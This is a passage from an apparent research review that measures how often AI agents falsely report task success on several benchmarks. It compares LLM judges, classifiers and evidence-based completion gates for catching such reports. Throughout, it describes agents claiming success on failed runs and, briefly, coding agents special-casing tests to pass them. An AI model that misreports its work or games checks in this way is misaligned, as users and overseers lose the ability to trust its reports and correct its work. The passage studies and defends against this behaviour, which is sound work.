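A remedy for one failure can make the other worse. A penalty for effort stops the paperclip maker after a few recounts, but it also gives an agent that only has to pass the tests another reason to cheat, because a one-line special case usually takes less work than a correct program.

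## How often AI agents misjudge whether they have finished

An agent can falsely report success without exploiting a test, because it misjudges whether it has finished. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a hidden test of whether G holds at the end of a run, a record of what the agent claimed, and separate scores for the two. They hide the test because an agent that sees the result can repeat it as its own claim, or fit its work to the test, as coding agents did on ImpossibleBench. Most benchmarks score only whether G holds, so an agent that admits failure gets the same zero as one that falsely reports success.

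The agent's final report is itself a success signal for the person who reads it. Here f is the share of failed runs that the agent reports as successes, and t is the share of successful runs that it reports as successes. Most published figures are values of f. Because f is a share of failed runs rather than of all runs, an agent that rarely fails can have a high f and still make few false reports of success.

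### Customer service and personal apps

Advani studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A program checks whether the final state of the simulated system matches the task. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and Advani searched their closing messages in those runs for set phrases. Advani counted "successfully" and "has been" as claims of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as admissions of failure. Messages with phrases of both kinds, or of neither, counted as ambiguous.

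| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| Failed runs reported as successes | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Failed runs with an admission of failure | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Failed runs with an ambiguous message | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False success reports as a share of all runs | about 10% | about 10% | 0.4% |

A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5 percent of them. However, the phrases show only that the agent claimed to have done something, and the program shows only that the task as a whole failed. An agent that made one of two required refunds, and truthfully reported that one, would also be counted as falsely reporting success.

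The eight models, which include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old. They reported between 13 percent (GPT-5.2) and 79 percent (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to explain why an action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

Telecom may differ because the simulated customers can operate and inspect their own phones, so they can tell the agent if a repair has not worked. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one of the three domains works this way and it produced just 15 false success reports. The list of phrases also includes refunds, orders and reservations, so it may miss claims about phones. But wording alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom message were a false report, the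 share would be 21 percent, less than half the airline figure.

Advani avoided phrase matching in a second benchmark, AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. These agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish. Advani left out runs without a status, as well as two agent designs that never wrote "fail". In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8 percent), the agent reported "success". The share was lower for shopping tasks on Amazon (65 percent) than for music tasks on Spotify (94.5 percent), perhaps because an agent is more likely to notice that an order has not gone through. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are more than two years old, so these numbers are weak evidence about current agents.

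Agents using the two AppWorld designs reported success in 2,014 runs, and 71 percent of those reports were false. For the retail agents, the share could be as low as 12 percent. The AppWorld agents' f was less than twice the retail agents', but they had completed only 24 percent of the tasks on which they left a status, compared with 78 percent for the retail agents.

### Whether another AI can spot a false report

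Companies often have a second language model, a judge, read an agent's transcript and decide whether it succeeded. Advani tested five judges on a sample of genuine successes and false success reports from tau2-bench. Each judge's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score, 0.64, when it read transcripts without the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when Advani gave it the full task specification.

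Advani attributes the judges' errors to confident language. All the runs compared had failed, but the judges considered failure much more likely when the agent admitted it than when the agent falsely reported success. Removing the closing messages raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64, but it made almost no difference to Llama 3.3's score and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's, so confident closing messages are probably not the whole problem. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

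Simple statistical classifiers that weigh the words and word pairs in a transcript scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks they had not seen in training. Unlike the judges, they had learned from labeled examples of the same kind of service. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored only about 0.7. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score back to 0.83.

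When each flagged the most suspicious tenth of its runs, one of these classifiers caught 72 percent of the false reports and the best judge caught 13 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference because false reports were much more common in the judge's runs. Advani's figures for how many flags were correct imply that false reports made up about 45 percent of the judge's runs and about 7 percent of the classifier's. Flagging a tenth of the judge's runs could therefore catch at most 22 percent of the false reports, even if every flag were right. The AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common false reports are. The classifier is still far from reliable, since half of its flags were false alarms.

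Advani's AppWorld comparison measures how well judges and a classifier separate false success reports from admitted failures. The best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. All of these runs failed, so a perfect judge of completion would call them all failures and score 0.5. A score near 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a judge is bad at detecting failure.

Judges also have trouble diagnosing runs known to have failed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into ten types, including stopping before the task is complete and continuing after it is complete. GPT-5.1, the best judge without special tools, attributed failures with only 18 percent accuracy.

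### Household agents without feedback

Customer-service agents at least get replies from the software they use. In VIGIL, the household test with a compulsory final report, Chen and colleagues gave agents no message about whether an action had worked. Each episode allowed between 5 and 40 steps. The test's two scores are:

- W is the share of episodes in which the goal holds at the end.
- B is the share in which the goal holds and the agent has also ended the episode with a correct report.

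Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, but their B scores differed by 19.7 percentage points. The table compares them with two other models.

| Model | W | B | Success reported, goal not met | No report, goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 225 of 423 (53%) | 4 of 577 (1%) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 353 of 596 (59%) | 17 of 404 (4%) |
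| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 49 of 601 (8%) | 201 of 399 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 650 of 748 (87%) | 15 of 252 (6%) |

InternVL's main problem was overrunning. In half of the episodes where it had met the goal, it used up its steps without reporting, mostly by continuing to move around the house. Chen and colleagues calculated that adding a "success" report at the end of every episode would have raised its B score from 17.4 to 29.1 percent.

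Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem. It reported success in 87 percent of the episodes where it had not met the goal, yet its W and B scores are only 4.1 points apart. False success reports do not lower B, because failed episodes already count as zero, so researchers have to count these reports separately.

Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, the agent had made no measurable progress towards the goal in 65 to 88 percent of false success reports. The agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report simply to end the episode. When agents correctly reported success, they usually did so within two steps of meeting the goal.

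Some errors came from misreading the image. In one episode, the agent only had to report whether a microwave was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that it was closed, but Doubao-Seed-1.8, starting from the same image, reported that it was open.

Chen and colleagues then told the ten models whenever an object was out of reach or an obstacle blocked their path. This feedback covered only individual actions, so the agents still had to judge whether they had met the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's W score rose by 13.9 points and its B score by 13.0, so it correctly reported nearly all of its additional successes. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points, and its B score rose by only 0.9. InternVL ran into obstacles less often but failed to report about as often as before.

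### Newer models controlling a robot

Several of the models in these studies are now old, but *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang et al., 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on a simulated two-armed robot. The models write programs that move the arms, look at camera images and try again if something goes wrong. There are 25 tasks, including stacking bowls, hanging up a mug and opening a microwave, and each model attempted each one three times. To finish, the model calls a "done" function and states whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the objects' positions and, for four tasks, whether a required event, such as pressing a bell, took place.

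The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 with two different harnesses, the software that manages a model's memory and its calls to tools.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Successes reported as successes | 54 of 55 | 36 of 37 | 30 of 34 |
| Failures reported as successes | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 38 (34%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |
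| Failures reported as failures | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
| Failures without a claim | 3 of 20 | 11 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Success reports that were false | 3 of 57 (5%) | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |

The attempts without a claim ended because the agent reached its limit on tool calls or simulated time, so nobody knows what it would have reported. If those attempts are excluded, Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported success on almost half of its failures with either harness, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 3 of 17.

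These numbers are small. Even if the attempts were independent, 3 false reports in 20 failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 38 percent. The attempts are not fully independent, because the three attempts at each task start from the same scene.

Overruns were rare among these systems. Claude Opus 5 reached a limit without claiming success in four attempts that the hidden program counted as successes, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The six weaker systems ended most of their attempts without claiming success. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of 75 attempts, so its judgment can't be assessed. Gemini 3.6 Flash claimed success 37 times, and 19 of those claims were false.

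### Agents that keep using a failed source

An agent can also stop too late on a task it has not completed, by continuing with a method that no longer works. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents factual questions, a search tool and eight actions to find an answer. In one condition, the search tool was broken and always returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. After each search, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful. They used a copy so the question could not influence the agent itself.

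The agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 percent of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

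Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, but mostly did not make them stop because of the evidence. When told they had eight actions, the smaller models usually answered on the eighth, and with sixteen actions they waited for the sixteenth. When prompted to stop after five useless results in a row, agents followed the rule only partly or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues then had the software enforce the rule. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, it could only answer. The researchers compared average success across six conditions, including some where the search tool worked throughout or recovered after a few failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 50 to 60 percent and Qwen3-32B from 51 to 57 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 63 to 65 percent, which may be due to chance. It was also the only agent whose decisions to stop depended partly on the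 evidence when the rule was not enforced.

Qwen3-32B succeeded just as often when the prompt only stated the number of actions as it did under the enforced rule. But the rule made agents stop at the same point whether they had eight actions or sixteen, so a larger budget did not lead to more wasted searches.

The threshold of five also suited the experiment, in which any broken tool that recovered did so after at most three failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested a tool that recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success in that condition by 21 percentage points.

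Forcing an agent to answer can make it falsely report success instead of stopping late. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 170 of its 284 forced answers. The benchmark scores a missing answer no better than a wrong one, so guessing can't lower the agent's score. A user who would rather hear "I could not find out" than a wrong guess needs a rule that lets the agent stop searching without claiming success.

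### Stopping early and stopping late

Agents differ in how well they can tell success from failure, as well as in how readily they stop. Readiness to stop could explain the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and InternVL, since each rarely made the mistake that the other made often. But in VIGIL, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never overran, while InternVL did so half the time, and Gemini also met the goal and reported it correctly more than three times as often as InternVL. GPT-6 Astra made few mistakes of either kind on the robot tasks.

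A success report multiplies the odds that G holds by t/f. Among runs that ended with a claim, this ratio was about 1.3 for the AppWorld agents, 2 for Claude Opus 5 and 6 for GPT-6 Astra. Even GPT-6 Astra's reports were weaker evidence than the port robot's camera check, which had a ratio of 19.

These three ratios can't establish a trend over time, because the tasks differ as much as the models do. A robot's camera may plainly show that a block has fallen, while a missing database entry doesn't show up in a conversation unless the agent looks for it. Comparing generations of models would require running old and new ones on the same tasks and recording their claims in the same way.

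The studies also suggest limiting fruitless searching to address late stopping, and requiring evidence before an agent can finish to address early stopping. Either remedy could make an agent's main problem worse if applied to the wrong agent. For example, requiring evidence could worsen late stopping in InternVL, which already failed to stop in half of the episodes where it had succeeded.

### Errors in the simulation and the hidden test

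All of these figures come from simulated conversations, which do not cover what happens later, such as a customer discovering a missing refund after a week and writing in again. VIGIL also requires agents to file a report, which may produce false claims that they would not make if they could simply stop. The wording of VIGIL's instructions seems to matter less. When Chen and colleagues removed two warnings against unsupported success reports, B changed by at most 4.8 points in each of 20 openly available models.

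Errors in the hidden test are a more serious problem for measuring f, especially when agents usually succeed. Suppose an agent meets the goal in 950 of 1,000 runs and always reports the outcome truthfully. If the hidden test wrongly rejects 2 percent of the successful runs, it adds 19 false failures to the 50 real ones. The agent reported success in those 19 runs, so its measured f is 19 out of 69, or 28 percent, although its true f is zero.

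Lyu and colleagues found errors of this kind in the existing robot tests they built on. One test accepted an opened laptop only if the robot had used a particular arm, although the instructions did not specify one. Another required each of two shoes to go in a specific place, although the instructions did not say which went where. A third was too lenient and could accept bread the robot was still holding above the pan. The researchers corrected these tests and showed that every task was solvable, but they could not rule out further errors. If the test was wrong about one of GPT-6 Astra's three false success reports, its rate of false success reports would drop from 15 to 11 percent.

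A test can also accurately check a goal that leaves out something important. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the runs counted as successes by tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. For instance, an agent might make the right refund without first checking whether the customer was entitled to it. Its report of success is false only if G includes that check.

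Results also depend on when the test runs. The original robot tests recorded a success as soon as the condition held, even if the robot later knocked over the bowls it had stacked. Lyu and colleagues check 21 of their 25 tasks at the end of the attempt, so an agent that finishes the stack and then knocks it over fails.

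## Requiring evidence before an agent may stop

An agent's claim of success is often weak evidence, so some developers no longer let that claim end a run. Their agents can only propose that they are done. A separate component, the gate, compares recorded evidence with the task and either ends the run or sends the agent back to work.

*Fyan* (2026) presents a system that turns mathematical documents into computer-checked proofs. When the agent writes "COMPLETE", the system treats this as a request to stop. Ordinary code checks, among other things, that the project builds, that no proof contains a placeholder and that the agent has not altered an approved theorem. If evidence is missing or out of date, the code refuses the request. *Loop Engineering* (2026) also ties evidence to the current version of the work, so a test that passed before the last edit no longer counts.

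*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a simple test of whether a system ignores an agent's claim that it has finished. Developers pair an agent that always makes this claim with a gate that always refuses. The run must halt without the system recording the task as done.

A language model can also decide whether the agent may stop. In *StateAct* (2026), where agents operate a computer, this model receives the task instruction and the machine's stored data but none of the agent's messages. It must find the file or database that the task names, and it rejects evidence found only in a side file the agent created. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) lets a verifier veto a completion but not overrule a failed automatic check.

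### A certificate for every answer

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, developed a strict gate for agents that answer questions by calling tools. The method, evidence-carrying termination, uses three documents:

- The task contract lists the required answers, the calculations the agent may use, and the people, items and dates that the evidence must cover. The agent does not write it.
- The evidence ledger contains a receipt for each tool call, which records what the agent asked, what the tool returned and whether the call succeeded. A trusted program, the adapter, writes the receipts.
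- The certificate is the agent's proposal to stop. For each answer, it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that leads from one to the other.

Suppose the task is to find out how much customer 17 spent in March. The agent finds three orders, for $50, $70 and $120. Its certificate gives the total as $240, cites the three receipts and names the calculation "sum". The verifier, which contains no language model, then goes through these steps:

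1. It checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, using short codes computed from their contents.
2. It checks that every required answer is present and that the certificate contains no forbidden extras.
3. It looks up each receipt and checks that the call took place, succeeded and returned validated data.
4. It checks that the receipts cover the right customer and dates, and that there are as many as the contract requires.
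5. It checks that the contract allows the calculation.
6. It repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's value.

If every check passes, the verifier returns "complete". Otherwise it returns "continue" with reason codes that identify the problem. An order from April would produce a scope code, and a total of $250 would produce a replay code. The verifier never returns an instruction to give up, because a failed check doesn't show that the task is impossible. A separate controller decides whether the agent should give up.

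Liu's guarantee resembles a loop invariant. Whenever the verifier returns "complete", the ledger supports every required answer. To conclude G from this, one must also assume that the contract states the whole task and that the ledger is accurate.

### Testing the verifier on faulty certificates

Liu built 48 tasks from artificial data, including lookups, totals, rankings and comparisons over time. Each task had one correct version and eight faulty ones:

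- The agent signaled completion without giving the required answers.
- The evidence concerned the wrong item.
- A tool call looked successful but contained an error.
- The evidence covered the wrong item or dates for the question's scope.
- One required answer was missing.
- The agent changed a value after retrieving it.
- The certificate cited a receipt that did not exist.
- The agent repeated a useless call although it had another way forward.

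Liu set aside 12 tasks for development, which left 36 correct cases, in which the agent should stop, and 288 faulty ones, in which it should continue.

| Method | Correct cases it did not accept | Faulty cases it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the agent's completion signal | 0 of 36 | 252 of 288 (88%) |
| Completion check from an existing agent program | 0 of 36 | 252 of 288 (88%) |
| Language model that reads the full record | 18 of 36 (50%) | 56 of 288 (19%) |
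| Reference method that knows the correct answers | 0 of 36 | 144 of 288 (50%) |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 36 | 0 of 288 |

The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the faults closely match the checks. Liu acknowledges that this favors the verifier and does not show how it would handle unknown kinds of error. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from 2025, so a newer one might also do better.

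The reference method accepted half of the faulty cases even though it had access to the correct answers, presumably because those faults removed the evidence for an answer without making the answer wrong. The test therefore measures how often an agent finishes without supporting evidence, which is not always the same as falsely reporting success.

Liu also removed the checks one at a time. Without the check for missing answers, the verifier accepted all 36 certificates that lacked an answer. Without the repeated calculation, it accepted all 36 altered values. Without the scope check, it accepted 12 of the 36 certificates with the wrong scope. Removing the check on failed tool calls or the check on nonexistent receipts made no difference, because other checks caught the same faults. Without a rule for finding other ways forward, the system gave up in all 36 cases of repeated calls. None of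 the faults tested the check on permitted calculations.

A second experiment let agents continue after a refusal. The main analysis covered 22 new tasks, with three runs of each task from a finished state and three from an unfinished one. From the unfinished state, agents stopped without sufficient support in 40 of 66 runs under the existing program's full controller, 18 under the language model and none under Liu's verifier. Over both starting states, they reached a supported completion in 92 of 132 runs under the full controller, 64 under the language model and 97 under Liu's verifier.

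The stricter gate therefore did not reduce the number of completed tasks in this experiment. It used about 0.9 more decision turns per run than the controller and cost a quarter of a cent more. The agent still has to find the missing evidence after the gate refuses an unsupported answer, and 35 of the gate's 132 runs ended without a supported completion.

### Verified, refuted or inconclusive

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an executor designed for cases where a tool or sensor gives no clear answer. In the paper's simulation, a rover maintains a base near the Moon's south pole. A language model plans the work, and the executor decides which actions the rover may perform and when the mission is over.

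In one mission, a power unit has failed because of a broken module, and the only spare is unusable too. The remaining good modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The rover needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive and becomes unavailable once Earth sets below the horizon.

The executor records each statement about the base as true, false or undecided. After every action, it uses measurements to judge whether each intended effect occurred:

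| Evidence for an effect | Record after the action |
|---|---|
| Verified | The effect is true |
| Refuted | The effect is false |
| Inconclusive | Undecided, even if the executor knew the answer before |

For example, the executor uses the position of the gripper's jaws, the height of the lift and the movement in the camera image to judge whether the rover has picked something up. It never relies on a controller's message that the action is complete. If the rover puts a container down outside the camera's view, the evidence is inconclusive, and any yes-or-no verdict would be a guess.

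Only trusted initial knowledge, sensor readings and these judgments enter the record. If the language model outputs a statement that the power is back, the record does not change. Entries in the base's inventory count as guesses, which the planner may use but the executor does not rely on.

How much evidence an action requires depends on whether the rover can undo it. The executor allows a reversible action unless a precondition is known to be false. Before an irreversible action, every precondition must be known to be true. If one is still unknown, the executor calculates which set of measurements would settle it in time using the fewest resources.

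The executor reports success only when its record establishes every part of G. It can also stop in a certified hold, which names an irreversible action the rover cannot safely perform. Either Earth has refused approval, it is too late to ask, or no remaining measurements can establish the preconditions. Huang and colleagues prove that no policy could perform the action during the rest of the mission if it bases its decisions on this record and the time and requires verified preconditions.

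The proof covers only the blocked action, so another repair might still reach the goal. If the planner proposes the blocked action anyway, the executor can end a mission that a better planner would have completed.

### When the rover is certain to stop

The safety theorem assumes that the initial knowledge, the sensor readings and all conclusive judgments are correct, and that the model correctly lists what each action can change. Under these assumptions, everything in the record is true whenever the executor decides whether to act, so the executor never performs an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes. The same reasoning applies to stopping, because G must be true if the record establishes it.

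The termination theorem needs further conditions:

- A sensor without a deadline can settle every statement, apart from Earth's approval and the equipment readings that the rover receives continuously.
- If an action's preconditions are true, it has at least a probability ρ above zero of achieving all its effects, and at least a probability q above zero of producing conclusive evidence about all of them. These chances are independent of each other and of what happened before.
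- At every point, a plan of at most L steps could reach the goal, and the rover can reach every sensor it may still use through reversible actions.
- The planner finds such a plan whenever one exists.

Under these conditions, the run terminates with probability one, either with G established or in a certified hold. If all actions work and all evidence is conclusive, it takes at most

N = 4|P| + 2|A| + Nₓ + 2

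episodes, where an episode lasts from one call to the planner to the next. |P| is the number of statements in the record, |A| the number of sensing actions, and Nₓ the largest number of changes that can occur without the rover causing them.

If actions can fail, the proof uses the chance that everything works for the next N episodes. These contain at most LN actions, so the chance is at least (ρq)^(LN), whatever has happened before. The probability that the run is still going after k blocks of N episodes is therefore at most

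(1 − (ρq)^(LN))ᵏ,

which tends to zero as k grows.

This gives no useful time limit. For repairs to power equipment, N is 1,523. With 16 steps per episode and the rates that Huang and colleagues measured, the guaranteed chance of finishing within one block is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Simulated runs were much shorter. In 1,000 trials without sensor errors, every run ended with the goal verified, after a median of 4 episodes and a maximum of 25.

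Nobody can prove that a language model always finds a plan when one exists, so the rover's software also ends a run after 80 actions or 200 planner calls. These limits don't weaken the safety theorem, but a run that reaches a limit ends without a verified goal or a certified hold.

### Hazardous actions and false completions

Huang and colleagues first ran fast simulations in which a search program replaced the language model. They counted hazardous actions, which are irreversible actions the rover performed while a precondition was false. With correct sensor readings, their executor performed no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials, even when every inventory entry was false or the researchers tampered with every plan that contained an irreversible action. A more permissive rule, which allowed an action unless a precondition was known to be false, led to a hazardous action in about 7 percent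 of trials.

They then introduced errors into some readings. Hazardous actions occurred in none of the 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1 to 2 percent, in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5 percent, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10 percent. In the detailed simulation of the rover, 0.72 percent of readings were wrong.

These counts do not measure false completions. A wrong reading leads to a hazardous action only if it concerns a precondition of an irreversible action. It leads to a false success report if it makes the last unmet part of G appear true, even on a mission with no irreversible actions. Huang and colleagues did not report how often the trials with wrong readings produced false success reports.

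Their detailed simulation does provide some evidence. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, planned 58 runs, and the executor reported success in 48. An evaluator with access to the true state counted 49 successes. The extra one was a mission that the rover completed but could not verify, so the counts imply that all 48 reports were true.

Under the permissive rule, the rover used the same evidence to decide when a mission was over. It took eight hazardous actions in 36 runs, yet its 25 success reports matched the evaluator's 25 successes. Checking evidence before the rover stops evidently does not prevent damage earlier in the run. There were no false success reports in the 20 failed runs under the two rules, which is compatible with an actual false-report rate of up to about 17 percent of failed runs.

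### Anthropic's rules for long coding runs

Programmers seldom have a complete list of measurements that would establish G. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 engineering post from Anthropic, describes a less formal approach for programs too large to build in one session. Each new session starts without any memory of the last. Late in a project, an agent would see that much of the program existed and declare the job done.

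Anthropic had the first agent expand the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 entries. One was that the "New Chat" button creates a new conversation, and it included five steps for testing this. Every entry started out marked as failing, so an agent that joined the project late could see how much work remained. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), the agents also had browser automation tools, which let them test the website as a user would.

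A feature list helps an agent notice forgotten work, but the agent may still judge a broken feature finished. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic reported that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. He split the job among three agents. A planner writes the specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it.

Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree on what will count as done. The evaluator then clicks through the running program and checks its data. If any score falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets a list of faults. When the program was a video game maker, one stage had 27 test criteria.

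Claude Opus 4.5 first built this program without the other agents, and the resulting games did not respond to the controls. With all three agents, the games were playable, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison does not isolate the evaluator's effect, because it involved only one run of each kind and the planner had also expanded the specification.

In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made it stricter, but it still missed bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

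Claude Opus 4.6 needed less supervision, so the engineer moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still found important faults in a music program, including a record button that switched on and off without recording sound.

### What the contract leaves out

A gate enforces only the written goal. In the t-shirt case, the agent changed most of a customer's pending orders but missed one. Its work could pass a contract that requires evidence of changed orders. A better contract would require a new search to find no pending t-shirt orders that are not both purple and size S.

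This search must also cover all the orders. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty with claims such as "a person approves every external email". If the party under audit writes the only record, an auditor cannot use it to show that nothing is missing. Protecting the record against later changes doesn't help, because an unaltered record can still be incomplete.

Some gates pass even when the agent has done no work. For example, the condition "no test fails" is true of a project that contains no tests. *Bounded Loops* calls a gate vacuous if it accepts an empty result, since it would also pass if somebody had deleted the work. Developers can detect a vacuous gate by running it on an empty project before the agent starts.

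A contract can also omit a feature by oversight. In Anthropic's designs, a language model writes the feature list or specification. If it leaves out something the user wanted, the evaluator has no criterion for that feature and may approve the program without it.

### When the record is accurate but the tool is wrong

A receipt can prove that a tool returned "ok" without proving that it did what the agent asked. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes office software with hidden side effects. In the paper's example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee also changes its priority. The tool's reply does not mention the change, but because of it the agent's next transfer violates company policy.

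Suppose the refund agent's contract requires a reply of "status: ok" from the payment system. The agent submits a certificate citing the reply, and the verifier returns "complete" because the receipt is genuine, belongs to the right request and contains "ok". This gate stops an agent from inventing a reply, but it doesn't change the reply's false-pass rate. With the earlier figures, the agent still closes 725 of 1,000 tickets, 60 of them without a refund.

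A better gate checks the customer's account in the payment ledger for an $80 refund for this order, dated after the request so that an earlier refund cannot count. *Loop Engineering* recommends doing such a check, where practical, through a system other than the one that carried out the action.

Suppose the ledger already shows 98 percent of the 700 completed refunds when the gate reads it, and one in every 1,000 missing refunds appears in it by mistake.

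| Gate | Tickets closed | Closed without a refund | Left open despite a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts "status: ok" | 725 | 60 | 35 |
| Reads the account | About 686 | 0.3 on average | 14 |

If the agent sends another request for every ticket that stays open, and 70 percent of those requests also work, the shop will pay about 10 of the 14 customers twice. A safer rule, based on the lunar rover's executor, is to treat a second payment as irreversible, because the agent may not be able to get the money back. Before paying again, the agent should verify that the original refund did not and will not go through.

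| The ledger shows | Evidence | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| An $80 refund for this order | Verified | Close the ticket |
| A final rejection of the request | Refuted | Send a new request |
| No entry, or a request still in progress | Inconclusive | Wait and read again, or hand the ticket to a person |

Some gates cannot read the account themselves. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, a user can set a condition with the /goal command, and a separate model decides after each turn whether it is met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic explains that this model cannot run commands or open files and judges only from the conversation. If the only evidence there is "status: ok", the model cannot detect that the refund is missing. The user can reduce this problem by requiring the agent to display the ledger entry, but the gate still depends on what the agent displays.

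### When the gate refuses finished work

A gate can also keep an agent working after it has reached the goal, as happened when a language model did not accept half of Liu's correct cases. Requiring many separate checks makes this more likely. Suppose a program has 27 finished features, and each feature's check passes with probability 0.98. If the errors are independent, all 27 checks pass only 58 percent of the time. With 200 features, they all pass about 2 percent of the time.

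The extra checks do not make any single check more reliable. If the 27th feature is broken and its own check has f = 0.05, the other 26 checks do not lower the 5 percent chance that the fault goes undetected. Rerunning each failed check once would let all 27 finished features pass in about 99 percent of cases, but a broken feature that failed would also get a second check, raising its overall probability of passing to almost 10 percent.

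The rover's evidence rules reduce false verdicts by leaving many questions undecided. Under these rules, only 0.26 percent of conclusive judgments were wrong, but 41 percent of judgments about button presses and 59 percent of those about removing modules were inconclusive. On the nine missions with faults, obstacles or wrong records, the median run took 991 seconds under the evidence rules and 801 under the permissive rule.

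Much of the delay can come from preparing to check. In one delivery, the rover needed an empty gripper to read a label, but it had already picked up the cargo. Reading the label took 5.7 seconds, but putting the cargo down, reading the label and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes.

A run also needs a way to end when the agent's work keeps failing the check. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a grader that compares an agent's work with a written list of criteria. The agent gets three attempts by default, and the user can allow up to 20. If the last attempt fails, the system reports that the agent has reached the limit instead of reporting success.

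The limit matters because every further attempt gives bad work another chance to pass, as in the noisy loop. If the task is impossible and the grader's errors are independent with f = 0.05, 14 percent of runs end in a false completion with a limit of three attempts, and 64 percent do with a limit of 20.
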